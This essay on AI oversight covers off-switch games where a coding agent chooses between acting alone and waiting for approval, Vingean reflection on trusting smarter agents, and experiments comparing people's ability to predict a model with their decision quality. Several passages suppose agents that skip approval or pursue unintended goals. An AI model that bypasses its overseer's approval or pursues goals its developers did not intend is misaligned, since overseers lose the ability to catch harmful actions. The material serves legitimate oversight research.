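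If the players can't communicate, an agent that runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern earns the pair more than one that always waits. The overseer blocks on version 1.0 and allows on version 2.0, as before. The four equally likely cases yield +3, −1, 0 and +5, for an average of 7/4. Garber and colleagues report that this is the only optimal pair of policies. The overseer sees only the version, which is independent of the code type, so she has a 50% chance of guessing correctly whether the agent will run the code or wait. Compared with the agent that always waits, the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.75, while her simulation score falls from 100% to 50%.

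The overseer makes the same choices under both policies, and she could make them without knowing anything about when the agent waits. The entire gain of 3/4 comes from the agent using what it knows about legacy code. Running that code is a good bet because it gains 3 when it works and loses only 1 when it doesn't.

### What the overseer can infer from an action

Garber and colleagues describe waiting as a form of implicit communication. An overseer who knows the agent's policy can infer that a waiting agent has modern code. In their solution this inference doesn't change what she does, but it is easy to find a policy for which it would. The following variation isn't in their paper.

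Suppose the agent waits for approval when the code is legacy and shuts itself down when the code is modern, perhaps because its developers stopped it from running modern code after a crash. An overseer who knows this policy can infer from any request that the code is legacy. She allows it on version 1.0, where it earns 3, and blocks it on version 2.0, where it would lose 1. The pair earns 3/4 on average. Another overseer assumes that the agent always waits, so she learns nothing from the request. She chooses by the average payoff for each version, blocking on version 1.0 and allowing on version 2.0. Since the agent only makes requests for legacy code, she allows only legacy code on version 2.0, and the pair earns −1/4 on average.

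Before the agent acts, both overseers know only which version their computer runs, so neither can predict better than chance whether the agent will wait or shut down. The first knows that the two outcomes are equally likely, while the second always predicts "wait" and is right half the time. They get the same simulation score, but their payoffs differ by 1.

The table adds a policy, also not in the paper, in which the agent waits on modern code and shuts down on legacy code.

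| Agent's policy | Payoff if the overseer knows the policy | Payoff if she assumes it always waits | Best possible forecast from the version alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always waits | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Runs legacy code, waits on modern code | 7/4 | 7/4 | 50% |
| Waits on modern code, shuts down on legacy code | 5/4 | 5/4 | 50% |
| Waits on legacy code, shuts down on modern code | 3/4 | −1/4 | 50% |

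Knowing the policy raises the payoff only in the last row. In the two rows above it, the request shows that the code is modern, but an overseer who ignored this would make the same choices anyway, blocking on version 1.0 and allowing on version 2.0. In the last row, the request shows that the code is legacy, so the right choice is instead to allow on version 1.0 and block on version 2.0.

Bayes' rule gives the general relationship. Write h for the fact that only the agent can see and o for what the overseer sees:

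P(h | action, o) = P(h | o) × P(action | h, o) / P(action | o)

The fraction is the probability of the action when h is true divided by its overall probability. If the overseer could already predict the action with certainty from o, the fraction equals 1 and she learns nothing new about h from seeing the action. For example, she learns nothing from a permission request if the agent asks before every migration. If the agent asks only after finding live records in the table, she can infer from the request that the table contains live records, but only if she knows that this is when the agent asks.

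Knowing an agent's policy can therefore help an overseer with case-by-case approval, even when the overseer can already see the proposed action. The formal account in the previous section left this out because it assumed that the person and the model have the same input. Whether a simulation test detects this knowledge depends on which input it shows. If the test shows only the version, the two overseers in the variation both score 50%. If it also shows the code type, the overseer who knows the policy scores 100% and the other still scores 50%. Most forward simulation tests show people the model's full input, so they can detect this kind of knowledge. When approving actions, an overseer who can't see everything the agent sees would have to use the same knowledge in reverse, to infer the hidden fact from the action.

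People may not reliably use what an agent's behavior reveals. Garber and colleagues also study a human who ignores this information, as the second overseer does, and they think this model is more realistic. They cite experiments in which players who couldn't coordinate beforehand reasoned only one or two steps ahead about each other. A person could therefore score 100% on the full-input test and still treat a request for permission as uninformative.

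### More information can mean less deference

Garber and colleagues prove that if the agent's observations add nothing to what the overseer already sees, the agent can always defer without any loss to the pair. If the overseer's observations add nothing to the agent's, the agent never needs to defer. Neither result requires either player to know everything about the world. Between these extremes, giving the overseer more information can make the best agent defer less, though one might expect it to defer more.

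Their example has three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code, A and B:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +1 | −5 |
| **Version 1.1** | −2 | +3 |
| **Version 2.0** | +3 | +3 |

At first the overseer sees only the first digit of the version. If the digit is 1, the four possible cases average −0.75, so she blocks the code. If the digit is 2, she allows the code. The best agent waits with both types of code, and the pair earns (3 + 3)/6 = 1 on average.

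If the overseer can now see the full version number, she blocks on 1.0, where code B would lose 5, and allows on 1.1 and 2.0. If the agent still waited every time, the pair would earn 7/6. But she would also block code A on 1.0, where it works, because she can't tell the two types apart. The agent does better by running code A without asking and waiting only with code B, which raises the payoff to 4/3.

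The overseer now knows more, the pair earns more, and the agent asks less often, but she predicts the agent less accurately. When she saw one digit, she could be certain that the agent would wait. Now she has to guess whether it has code A or code B, so her simulation score falls from 100% to 50%. Someone who tracked only that score might conclude that her understanding had declined.

Letting the agent send messages also has mixed effects. If the agent can report everything it sees, it is again optimal for it to always defer, and in the File Deletion Game a single message giving the code type is enough to raise the payoff to 2. But when the agent has more to report than its messages can carry, Garber and colleagues show that adding one more possible message can make an agent that always deferred almost never defer. If the overseer ignores what the agent's behavior reveals, having more information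 of her own can even lower the payoff.

These results concern ideal players who share a payoff, interact once and lose nothing by asking. Garber and colleagues don't know how often situations like their examples occur in practice. They also warn that the shared payoff may leave out some of what the human cares about, in which case an agent that maximizes it by acting alone could do harm. The examples still show that an overseer's simulation score and the quality of the joint decisions can move in opposite directions.

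### Expecting success without predicting the moves

An overseer may also have good reason to let an agent act even when the overseer can't predict what it will do. In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates this with the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Yudkowsky, a weak player, can't tell where Kasparov will move, though he can rule out some blunders and assign rough probabilities to the other moves. He can still be very confident that Kasparov will win.

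Yudkowsky then imagines a second opponent, a computer that picks each move at random according to the probabilities he would give for Kasparov's next move in that position. His forecast is therefore the same for both opponents on every turn. If his probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that moves he rates at 10% happen about 10% of the time, his top guess is also right equally often against both. Yet he expects to lose to Kasparov and to beat the computer easily, because the computer will eventually play one of the terrible moves he thought unlikely. A simulation score would be the same for both, so it would not help someone choose which of them should play on their behalf.

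*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, tells the same story about Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov, and explains what a surprising move means from each player. Deep Blue picks the move it rates highest, so if it plays something an observer thought unlikely, the move is probably better than the observer realized. If the randomized imitator plays the same move, it has probably just picked a bad one at random. This is another inference from an action to a hidden fact, and it depends on knowing how the player chooses its moves. An overseer has the same problem when an agent proposes an unexpected command. The overseer can't tell from the failed forecast whether the agent noticed something they missed or made a mistake.

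The two opponents would not look alike to a perfectly rational reasoner with unlimited computing power, because it could work out entire games and its beliefs about the result would follow from its beliefs about the moves. Yudkowsky and Arbital both note that the gap between the two kinds of belief exists only because real people can't do this.

In a companion essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what confidence in the outcome is based on. His example is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive. That prediction requires knowing that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city. One commenter replied that this is unremarkable, since anyone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating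 will come on. The comparison shows that the prediction requires a system with a known target and enough control over the room to reach it, but not a very intelligent system.

Each of these supports can fail without the passenger noticing. If the friend secretly wanted him to miss the flight, the car would end up somewhere else, but the turns would be just as unpredictable to someone who doesn't know the city. The same might happen if the friend meant well but had an old map. The passenger would predict the turns at chance in both cases, just as he would with a well-meaning friend who knew the way, so his simulation score would be the same in all three.

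Knowledge of the agent's goal and knowledge of its competence also interact. Suppose a job is worth 10 if the agent achieves the goal the overseer intended, −50 if it achieves a different one, and 0 if it fails at whatever it was trying to do. Let q be the probability that it has the intended goal, and c the probability that it achieves the goal it has. Delegating the job is then worth

c × [10q − 50(1 − q)]

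The expression in brackets is positive only if q is above 5/6, or about 83%. At q = 0.9, an agent with c = 0.5 is worth 2 and a perfectly competent one is worth 4. At q = 0.8, they are worth −1 and −2. Learning that an agent is more capable than expected therefore raises its expected value for an overseer who is fairly sure of its goal and lowers it for one who isn't.

In chess the goal is easy to know, so Yudkowsky can assume that Kasparov is trying to win. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* bases its argument for trusting Deep Blue on the program's design. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't foresee its moves against Kasparov, but they knew how it searched through possible games, which gave them good reason to believe it was trying to win and reasoning effectively. Developers of language models don't write the decision procedure themselves, so they have weaker grounds for such beliefs. They can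 instead, as Arbital also suggests, look for a simple description that fits the results of an agent's past actions and treat it as the likely goal. Predicting behavior could help with this if the cases are well chosen. If an overseer can correctly predict what an agent does when a shortcut would satisfy the letter of an instruction but not its purpose, the overseer has learned something about the agent's goal.

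In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI researchers Soares and Fallenstein (2014) turned the chess observation into a requirement for theories of trust between agents. They consider an AI system deciding whether to build a more intelligent successor. The system can't decide by checking what the successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor wouldn't be any smarter. They call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, and they call reasoning about a smarter agent in this way Vingean reflection. The decision is a case of advance delegation in which a perfect simulation score is impossible by assumption, so any justification for approving the successor has to come from something else.

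Nobody has yet worked out in full what would justify trusting an agent whose actions one can't predict. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarizes a paper in which Fallenstein and Soares review models of agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors. Such an agent would like to argue that its own reasoning is sound, that its successor reasons in a similar way, and that the successor's reasoning is therefore sound too. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful and consistent formal system can't prove its own consistency, which blocks the first step. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that standard Bayesian decision theory suits the problem poorly because it assumes a reasoner who knows every logical consequence of their beliefs. For such a reasoner, knowing that a successor will act optimally would amount to knowing its policy. The existing results cover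 only limited kinds of agents, such as those that aim for an acceptable outcome instead of the best one.

The principle applies only where perfect play is out of reach, as Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states. In tic-tac-toe, a person who knows the best moves can predict a perfect player except when several moves are equally good, and greater intelligence cannot make an opponent less predictable. One reader of that article pointed out that a person could in principle predict every move Deep Blue makes by carrying out its calculations on paper, but this would take far too long to help an overseer, and the person would still not know why the moves were good.

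Confidence in the outcome is most useful for advance delegation. To test it, an overseer could be asked to predict results instead of actions, for instance whether the customers' names will still be in the table after the agent has finished. In case-by-case approval, general confidence in an agent favors the same answer to every request, so it doesn't help the overseer identify the one to refuse. A weak chess player who can veto Kasparov's moves should almost never do so, since the moves that look worst to a weak player may be the ones that win. The exception is when the overseer knows something relevant that the stronger party doesn't. A developer may be much worse than her coding agent at writing migrations, but if she knows that the `name` column holds the only copy of her customers' names and the agent can't find that out, she has a good reason to insist on being asked.

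## Experiments that measured both prediction and decisions

In the off-switch games, an overseer's simulation score could fall while the joint decisions improved. The players reason perfectly, so the result may not apply to people. Experimenters can check whether it does by giving several groups of people the same AI outputs but different information about the AI, then measuring how well each group predicts the outputs and how well it uses them.

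*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments of this kind, with 3,800 participants in total and hypotheses registered in advance.

### Apartment prices

Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a linear regression model, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area, maintenance fee and distance from the subway. With one exception, everyone also saw the same prediction. Participants either saw the model's weights or were given the model as a black box, and it used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or all eight.

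The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group that worked without a model. The others practiced on ten apartments, seeing the model's prediction before they gave an estimate and the true price afterwards. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. This produced two measures for each person:

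simulation error = |m − u_m|

deviation = |m − u_a|

Here m is the model's prediction, u_m is the person's guess at that prediction, and u_a is the person's own estimate of the price.

On the ten new apartments that were ordinary, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better to follow it closely. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model clearly had the smallest simulation errors. They also reported slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but their own estimates were no closer to the model's predictions than those of people with the hidden eight-feature model. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference in how far estimates deviated from the model's predictions, so it could have missed a smaller one.

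Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the last two apartments to test whether people would correct a large error. Apartment 12 was an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Both versions of the model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so they priced it $700,000 above an otherwise identical apartment with one bathroom. An invented apartment has no true price, but people without a model gave lower estimates than people with one, so the researchers treated a large deviation from the model's price as a correction. People who could see the model's weights deviated less than people who used the model without seeing them.

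Apartment 11 was a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, and the only one for which the two versions of the model gave different predictions. The results for it were less consistent. Deviation didn't differ reliably between groups that could see the weights and groups that couldn't, but people who saw the weights made larger errors in estimating the true price. People without any model made smaller errors than either.

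A second experiment, with 750 new participants, divided the prices by ten to match typical American housing prices. The results were much the same, so unfamiliarity with New York prices doesn't explain them.

It would be easy to conclude that people who simulate a model well become worse at catching its mistakes. But the group that saw all eight weights had the largest simulation errors, and the gap on apartment 12 was between visible and hidden models, whatever the number of features:

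| What participants saw | Predicting the model on ordinary apartments | Correcting apartment 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Two visible weights | best | less |
| Eight visible weights | worst | less |
| A hidden model | in between | more |

Weak correction was therefore associated with seeing the weights, not with skill at predicting the output. The group that saw eight weights also deviated most from the model on ordinary apartments, where deviating made their estimates worse. Because these comparisons are between groups, they don't show whether, among people who saw the same display, those who were better at predicting the model's output also made better decisions.

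### Why people missed the extra bathrooms

One possible cause is anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay near a number already in view. Participants gave their final estimates while their guess at the model's prediction was still on the screen. People who saw the two weights could work out the model's inflated price for apartment 12, so they had a high number in front of them. People with a hidden model tended to guess too low, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout, and this mistake may have given them a more sensible number to start from. If anchoring were the whole explanation, predicting the model accurately would itself have made people's final estimates worse.

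The other possible cause is information overload. People who were studying the model's weights may not have noticed that the apartment had more bathrooms than bedrooms.

In the third experiment, 999 participants estimated all twelve prices before they learned there would be a model. They then saw its prediction next to their own estimate and gave a final answer. This time, people who saw the weights corrected the model's predictions for the odd apartments about as much as people who didn't. Both accounts can explain this, because participants had looked at each apartment before they saw any weights, and the number on the screen was now their own estimate of the price rather than a guess at the model's.

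The third experiment also measured the model's influence more precisely, using the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the person's estimate before seeing the model's prediction, and u₂ is their estimate afterwards. Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of 0.5. Unlike deviation, the weight distinguishes people who moved toward the model's prediction from people who already agreed with it. The weight didn't differ reliably between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one either.

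In a pilot for this experiment, participants estimated an apartment's price, saw the model's prediction and revised their estimate before moving on to the next apartment. Unexpectedly, those who saw the model's two weights soon began to give first estimates close to predictions they hadn't yet seen. They had apparently started to price apartments the model's way, at $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. In the terms of the formal account, their f_H had moved toward g. This is a hazard for overseers, because a person who adopts a model's rule will predict the model well but will also find its mistakes reasonable.

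The fourth experiment, with 800 people, didn't have participants guess the model's prediction first. It used only the two-feature model and added an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. People who saw the weights again corrected less, so anchoring on their own guesses can't be the only cause. Some participants also saw a red message about the unusual layout, with an instruction to take it into account. They moved further from the model's inflated prices, and the gap between those who saw the weights and those who didn't disappeared for apartment 12. Any remaining gap for the smaller apartment could have been due to chance.

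This supports the view that the weights distracted people from the apartment, although "overload" seems a strong word for the effect of two numbers. It is also some evidence against the idea that the weights persuaded people that a third bathroom was worth another $350,000, since people who believed that should have resisted the message. But the message included instructions on what to do as well as what to notice, so some people may have lowered their estimates simply to comply.

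Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see from the visible weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they designed the odd apartments accordingly. They knew something about apartments and were looking for failures in advance, as an overseer might before granting an agent permissions. Their participants had the same weights but were pricing one apartment after another.

### Equal prediction scores and unequal decisions

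In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared two styles of explanation for an AI that judged whether a plate of food contained more than a certain percentage of fat. One showed four pictures of plates that the AI had matched as similar. The other listed the ingredients it had recognized. The researchers simulated the AI and made it right on 75% of the 24 plates.

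In the prediction experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer for each plate after seeing the plate, its true fat content and an explanation. In the decision experiment, a different group of 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, 19 saw the recommendation alone, and 18 had no AI. Everyone who saw explanations saw one style for half of the plates and the other style for the rest.

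| Share correct | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI's answer, all plates | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI's answer when its explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Deciding when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The prediction scores did not indicate that one style would be much better for catching errors. A general readiness to reject the AI's advice can't explain much of the difference, because people rejected right answers only slightly more often with pictures (22%) than with lists (19%), and that gap could be due to chance.

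The equal scores were also low. A participant could have scored 75% by ignoring the explanations and always predicting the true answer, which was on the screen. The experiment shows that average simulation scores didn't reveal which explanation helped people catch errors. Because the scores were low, it doesn't show that people who simulate an AI well still make poor decisions.

Which style is better for an overseer depends on the harm each kind of mistake does. For 100 plates, the percentages in the table imply these numbers of mistakes:

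| | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With similar plates | 16.5 | 9.25 | 25.75 |
| With a list of ingredients | 14.25 | 13 | 27.25 |
| Accepting everything | 0 | 25 | 25 |

Accepting everything produces the fewest mistakes. If accepting a wrong answer does k times as much harm as rejecting a right one, decisions made with the pictures do less harm than those made with the lists when k is above 0.6, and less harm than accepting everything when k is above about 1.05. Overall accuracy alone would not show this. Buçinca and colleagues found no reliable difference in overall accuracy between the styles.

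The researchers attribute the mismatch between their two experiments to attention. People have to study an AI's explanation to predict its answer, but they can skip it when making their own decision. Participants in the prediction experiment rated the lists as more demanding, so the researchers suspect that people in the decision experiment avoided the effort of checking them and accepted the AI's advice.

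Participants' preferences fit this account. In the prediction experiment, 62% said they would rather use the AI that showed pictures. In the decision experiment, 63% preferred the one that listed ingredients, although they caught fewer errors with it. Buçinca and colleagues then asked 11 more people to think aloud while making the same decisions, which probably made them consider the explanations. Eight of them preferred the pictures, as most people in the prediction experiment had. The sample was very small, and the researchers hadn't planned the think-aloud study as a test of attention.

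The two experiments also differed in ways other than the task. People knew the true fat content only in the prediction experiment, and the explanations in the decision experiment revealed the AI's answer. Only 65 people made decisions with explanations, though Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and report the same main results.

Paying attention to the AI isn't enough on its own. Participants in the first two apartment experiments had to predict the model's output before every decision, so they could hardly have ignored it, yet the people who predicted it best didn't use it any better. People judging plates of food seem to have looked too little at the explanation, while people pricing apartments seem to have looked too much at the model and too little at the apartment. Asking a developer to predict her coding agent's next command might keep her alert to the agent without making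 her check the database. A warning that the table holds live records would be closer to the message that helped in the fourth apartment experiment.

### Predicting an answer and predicting a failure

An experimenter can also ask participants directly whether the AI will be right. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that did this with Vicki, a model that answered questions about pictures. Some participants predicted Vicki's exact answer from a list, and others predicted only whether it would answer correctly. Each of the 280 participants did one of these tasks, with one question and 100 pictures.

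The ability to predict Vicki's answers overlaps with the ability to predict its failures, because participants could see the pictures and usually knew the right answer. Vicki nearly always answered "no" when asked whether it was raining. A person who had noticed this could look at a picture of a rainy street and predict both the answer and the failure. But predicting a failure can require less knowledge than predicting an answer. Someone who has learned that Vicki is bad at counting can expect it to miscount the people on a crowded street without knowing what number it will give.

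Some participants received feedback after every prediction for half of the pictures, then made predictions for the other half without feedback. Feedback raised accuracy in predicting Vicki's answer from 21% to 51%, but raised accuracy in predicting failures only from 63% to about 76%.

Those gains are hard to compare because Vicki had 1,000 possible answers but could only be right or wrong. It is fairer to compare people's scores with a simple rule for each task. Always guessing Vicki's most common answer to the question would have scored 31%, and always predicting that Vicki would be right would have scored 58%. People with feedback beat these rules by about 20 and 17 points respectively, so they seem to have learned similar amounts about Vicki's answers and its failures.

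The two tasks also used different pictures. In the failure task, Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed each question with a picture that someone had originally asked it about. In the answer task, they paired questions and pictures at random. Earlier work suggests that about 79% of such pairs make no sense, such as a question about the color of an umbrella paired with a picture that has no umbrella. A person could learn a lot about Vicki's habits from these pairs, but few of them had a right answer to compare with Vicki's.

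Explanations made no detectable difference to either task, whether they were maps of the parts of the picture that had influenced Vicki or a chart of its confidence in its five most likely answers. But a small neural network given Vicki's probabilities for all 1,000 answers predicted failures with 81% accuracy, compared with 61% for one given only the top five. The people who saw the confidence chart may therefore have had too little information to improve.

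Because no participant did both tasks, the results don't show whether practice at predicting answers makes a person better at predicting failures. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also didn't test whether either skill improves the results of people working with an AI, which they left to later work.

### What raises a simulation score

Simulation scores depend on the quality of the information people receive about an AI. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues on classifying curves, participants averaged 69.0% when the highlighted region was fully accurate, 62.5% when it overlapped 85% with the correct region, and 54.4% at 70% overlap. The drop from full accuracy to 85% could have been chance, but the further drop to 70% was clear. At 55% overlap, the average hardly changed because it was already close to the score expected from guessing.

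Individual scores varied widely around the averages. With fully accurate highlights, many participants scored either very well or near chance. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%. Less accurate highlights seem to have lowered the averages mainly by reducing the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than by lowering everyone's score by a similar amount.

Some participants with low prediction scores could still describe the AI's rule. The AI classified each curve by whether it had a peak or a valley in a certain place, and the highlight was supposed to show where. At 85% overlap, 17 participants described this rule correctly, but only 8 of them predicted at least 80% of the classifications. Some of the other nine may have known what to look for but looked in the wrong place. Others may have mentioned peaks without understanding the rule, and their written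 answers were too brief to rule this out.

In the apartment experiments, people predicted the model better with two visible weights than with eight. Together, the two studies suggest that people need accurate, simple information about an AI to predict its output. But people can have accurate, simple information about a bad rule. Baer and colleagues, whose simulated AI never made a mistake, suggest a follow-up that varies the accuracy of the AI and of the explanation separately. An accurate explanation might then show that the AI relies on an irrelevant feature. This would help people predict the AI, but it would help an overseer catch errors only if they realized the feature was irrelevant.

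### Understanding and decisions in the same people

In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) compared explanations on a task that people knew something about and one that they didn't. In one experiment, 782 participants predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 participants predicted whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area of forest. In a pilot study, 83% of people said they knew more about reoffending than about forests.

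For each of 32 decisions, participants gave an initial answer, saw the model's prediction with or without an explanation, and then gave a final answer. Wang and Yin used these answers to measure trust calibration, or how well people relied on the model when it was right and resisted it when it was wrong. Afterwards, the same participants answered questions about the model. According to Chen, Feng and colleagues, the tasks included guessing the model's prediction for a given profile, choosing the features that influenced it most and least, and saying how changing one feature would affect the prediction.

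The two measures didn't always improve together. The survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) reports that people in Wang and Yin's study answered questions about the model better when given either a ranking of features by importance or a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would alter the output. But counterfactual explanations didn't seem to improve trust calibration, even on the more familiar task of predicting reoffending. This study fits the report's question better than the food experiments do, because the same people made the decisions and answered the questions about the model. However, only part of the questionnaire tested forward simulation, so people could score higher without getting better at predicting the model's output.

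Explanations that showed how much each feature contributed to a prediction did better on the familiar task. Wang and Yin's extended study, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested whether explanations improved people's understanding of the model, helped them recognize its uncertainty, and helped them calibrate their trust in it. Many explanations did none of these when people knew little about the subject. People who knew more benefited in more ways from seeing each feature's contribution, even when the model was complex. This fits the formal result about people who have no task knowledge to combine with an explanation.

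People also tend to learn what the display shows. In *Why not both?* (2023), participants answered nine questions about a model after making decisions with its help. Those who had seen explanations did better on counterfactual questions and questions about which features mattered overall than those who had seen only predictions. Participants who had seen the model's uncertainty instead of explanations showed no such improvement. Designers can't assume that overseers will learn to recognize errors from information about something else.

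Recent experiments with language models often measure only prediction or only decisions. For instance, Hong and Roth measured how accurately people predicted GPT-4's answers from its explanations and how difficult they found the task, while Irons and colleagues measured whether people caught wrong answers. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) covered more kinds of task but used language models in place of human readers.

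*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested understanding, error recognition and decisions in the same 42 people. The researchers deliberately built a poor model to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, season and time of day. They trained it on too little data, so it learned some implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong wind. All participants saw charts of how each input affected the predictions. Some could also question an assistant built on an OpenAI language model, and the rest could read a fixed set of questions and answers.

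Participants first practiced with feedback on eight cases where the model did well and eight where it did badly. Then they predicted rentals for new cases without feedback or assistance, with a bonus for accuracy. Their average error was 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model. They correctly answered 48% of the questions about the model's behavior (guessing would give 20%) and 33% of the questions about where it made large errors (guessing would give 17%). People with the language-model assistant did no better than people with the fixed answers.

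People improved on the flawed bicycle model, which is encouraging. In the apartment experiments, by contrast, participants would have been more accurate on ordinary apartments if they had copied the model. But the bicycle model was much easier to improve on, and participants had been told to expect mistakes and had seen many. Ordinary knowledge about cycling in the wind may have helped them as much as anything they learned about the model. They could also have reduced their errors by averaging their own guesses with the model's, since two imperfect estimates often err in different directions.

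Everyone in the pilot study saw the charts, so there was no comparison group. The pilot therefore can't show that understanding the model caused the better predictions. Kruschel and colleagues plan a larger study of what caused them.

### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

Missing task knowledge may explain why explanations helped people so little in predicting forest cover, but it doesn't explain the results for apartment 12. People without a model gave that apartment a lower price. Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, those who saw the weights presumably knew about as much about bathrooms, but they didn't use that knowledge until a message pointed out the layout.

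In the food experiments, people without the AI answered only 46% of the questions correctly, so they evidently knew little about the fat content of the plates. When shown pictures, people still overruled the AI on 63% of the plates it got wrong. They could do this without knowing much about nutrition if the explanation showed a mistake they could recognize, such as confusing churros and chocolate sauce with sweet potato fries and barbecue sauce.

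A warning can help an overseer who knows enough but overlooks a detail, while an overseer who lacks the knowledge needs training or evidence they can check. To find out which problem participants had with apartment 12, an experimenter could ask them afterwards how much a third bathroom adds to the value of a one-bedroom apartment. Someone who says "very little" but accepted the model's price probably missed the layout, while someone who says "$350,000" may never have known better or may have learned that number from the model. Asking before they see the model would separate those last two possibilities, but it might also remind them to count the bathrooms.

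## Studies of people taught by an AI system

An overseer who lacks the knowledge to judge an AI system's output might learn it from the system, if the system is better at the task. In a teaching study, people examine a system's decisions to improve their own. A convenient measure of what they have learned is how often they make the same choice as the system. This is close to a simulation score, although they are looking for the best choice rather than trying to guess the system's.

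### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach chess ideas to four of the world's top grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. The ideas came from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. The researchers represented each idea, or concept, as a vector in the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a position. They found the concepts in four steps:

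1. AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before it moves. The researchers compared the line it preferred with lines it had rated as worse.
2. They looked for a vector v with v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along a worse one. Of the vectors that met this condition, they took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which sets most entries to zero.
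3. They kept a concept only if they could teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating it. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
4. They removed another 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games did not consistently describe them better than human games did.

Each grandmaster worked on a different set of three or four concepts but was not told what the concepts were. The grandmasters first solved puzzles without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts.

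| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6 points |

The last row is slightly inconsistent, since 7 of 15 would be a gain of 9 points. The first version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives the final score as 44%, which fits 7 of 16.

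The percentages make the gains look larger than they are. Each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles, but that figure appears to count all three phases, and the gains amount to 5, 3, 2 and 1 puzzles. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The reported standard error of 0.12 looks too small, because if each change is a whole number of puzzles, those counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain would still be more than twice its standard error, so some improvement is likely, but much less certain than it would be with an error of 0.12.

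It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. When Schut and colleagues taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison, and it improved much less on the concept puzzles. The human study had no such comparison, so the grandmasters may have learned the concepts or only learned to look for stranger moves. The researchers acknowledge the second possibility and call the study a proof of concept, though they argue that players at this level already look for unobvious moves.

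### What agreement with a stronger player measures

Agreement with AlphaZero is a fair stand-in for good play because the student and the program both want to win, and because AlphaZero's moves are usually close to the best available. The argument can be made exact. Let the loss from a move be how much it lowers the player's chance of winning compared with the best move. Let a be the share of positions where the student picks the teacher's move, ε the teacher's average loss over all the positions, and L the largest possible loss. Then

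student's average loss ≤ ε + (1 − a) × L

The student's loss equals the teacher's when they agree and is at most L when they disagree. If they agree 95% of the time, the teacher's average loss is 0.01, and L is 1, then the student's average loss is at most 0.06.

The bound is almost useless at the grandmasters' scores, because a player who rejects AlphaZero's move may have found another that is just as good. The researchers reduced this problem by filtering the puzzles for quality. They also looked for concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, and ignored pairs of lines that the program rated about equally. A wrong answer is therefore more likely to be a real mistake than in an ordinary position.

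AlphaZero and human players can also have slightly different goals. In one puzzle from the 2023 version, AlphaZero's solution was a pawn move to g4 that forced a draw, and a grandmaster called it wrong in practice. A human opponent might blunder if the game continued, so a competitive player may have good reason to avoid a draw that a perfect player would accept.

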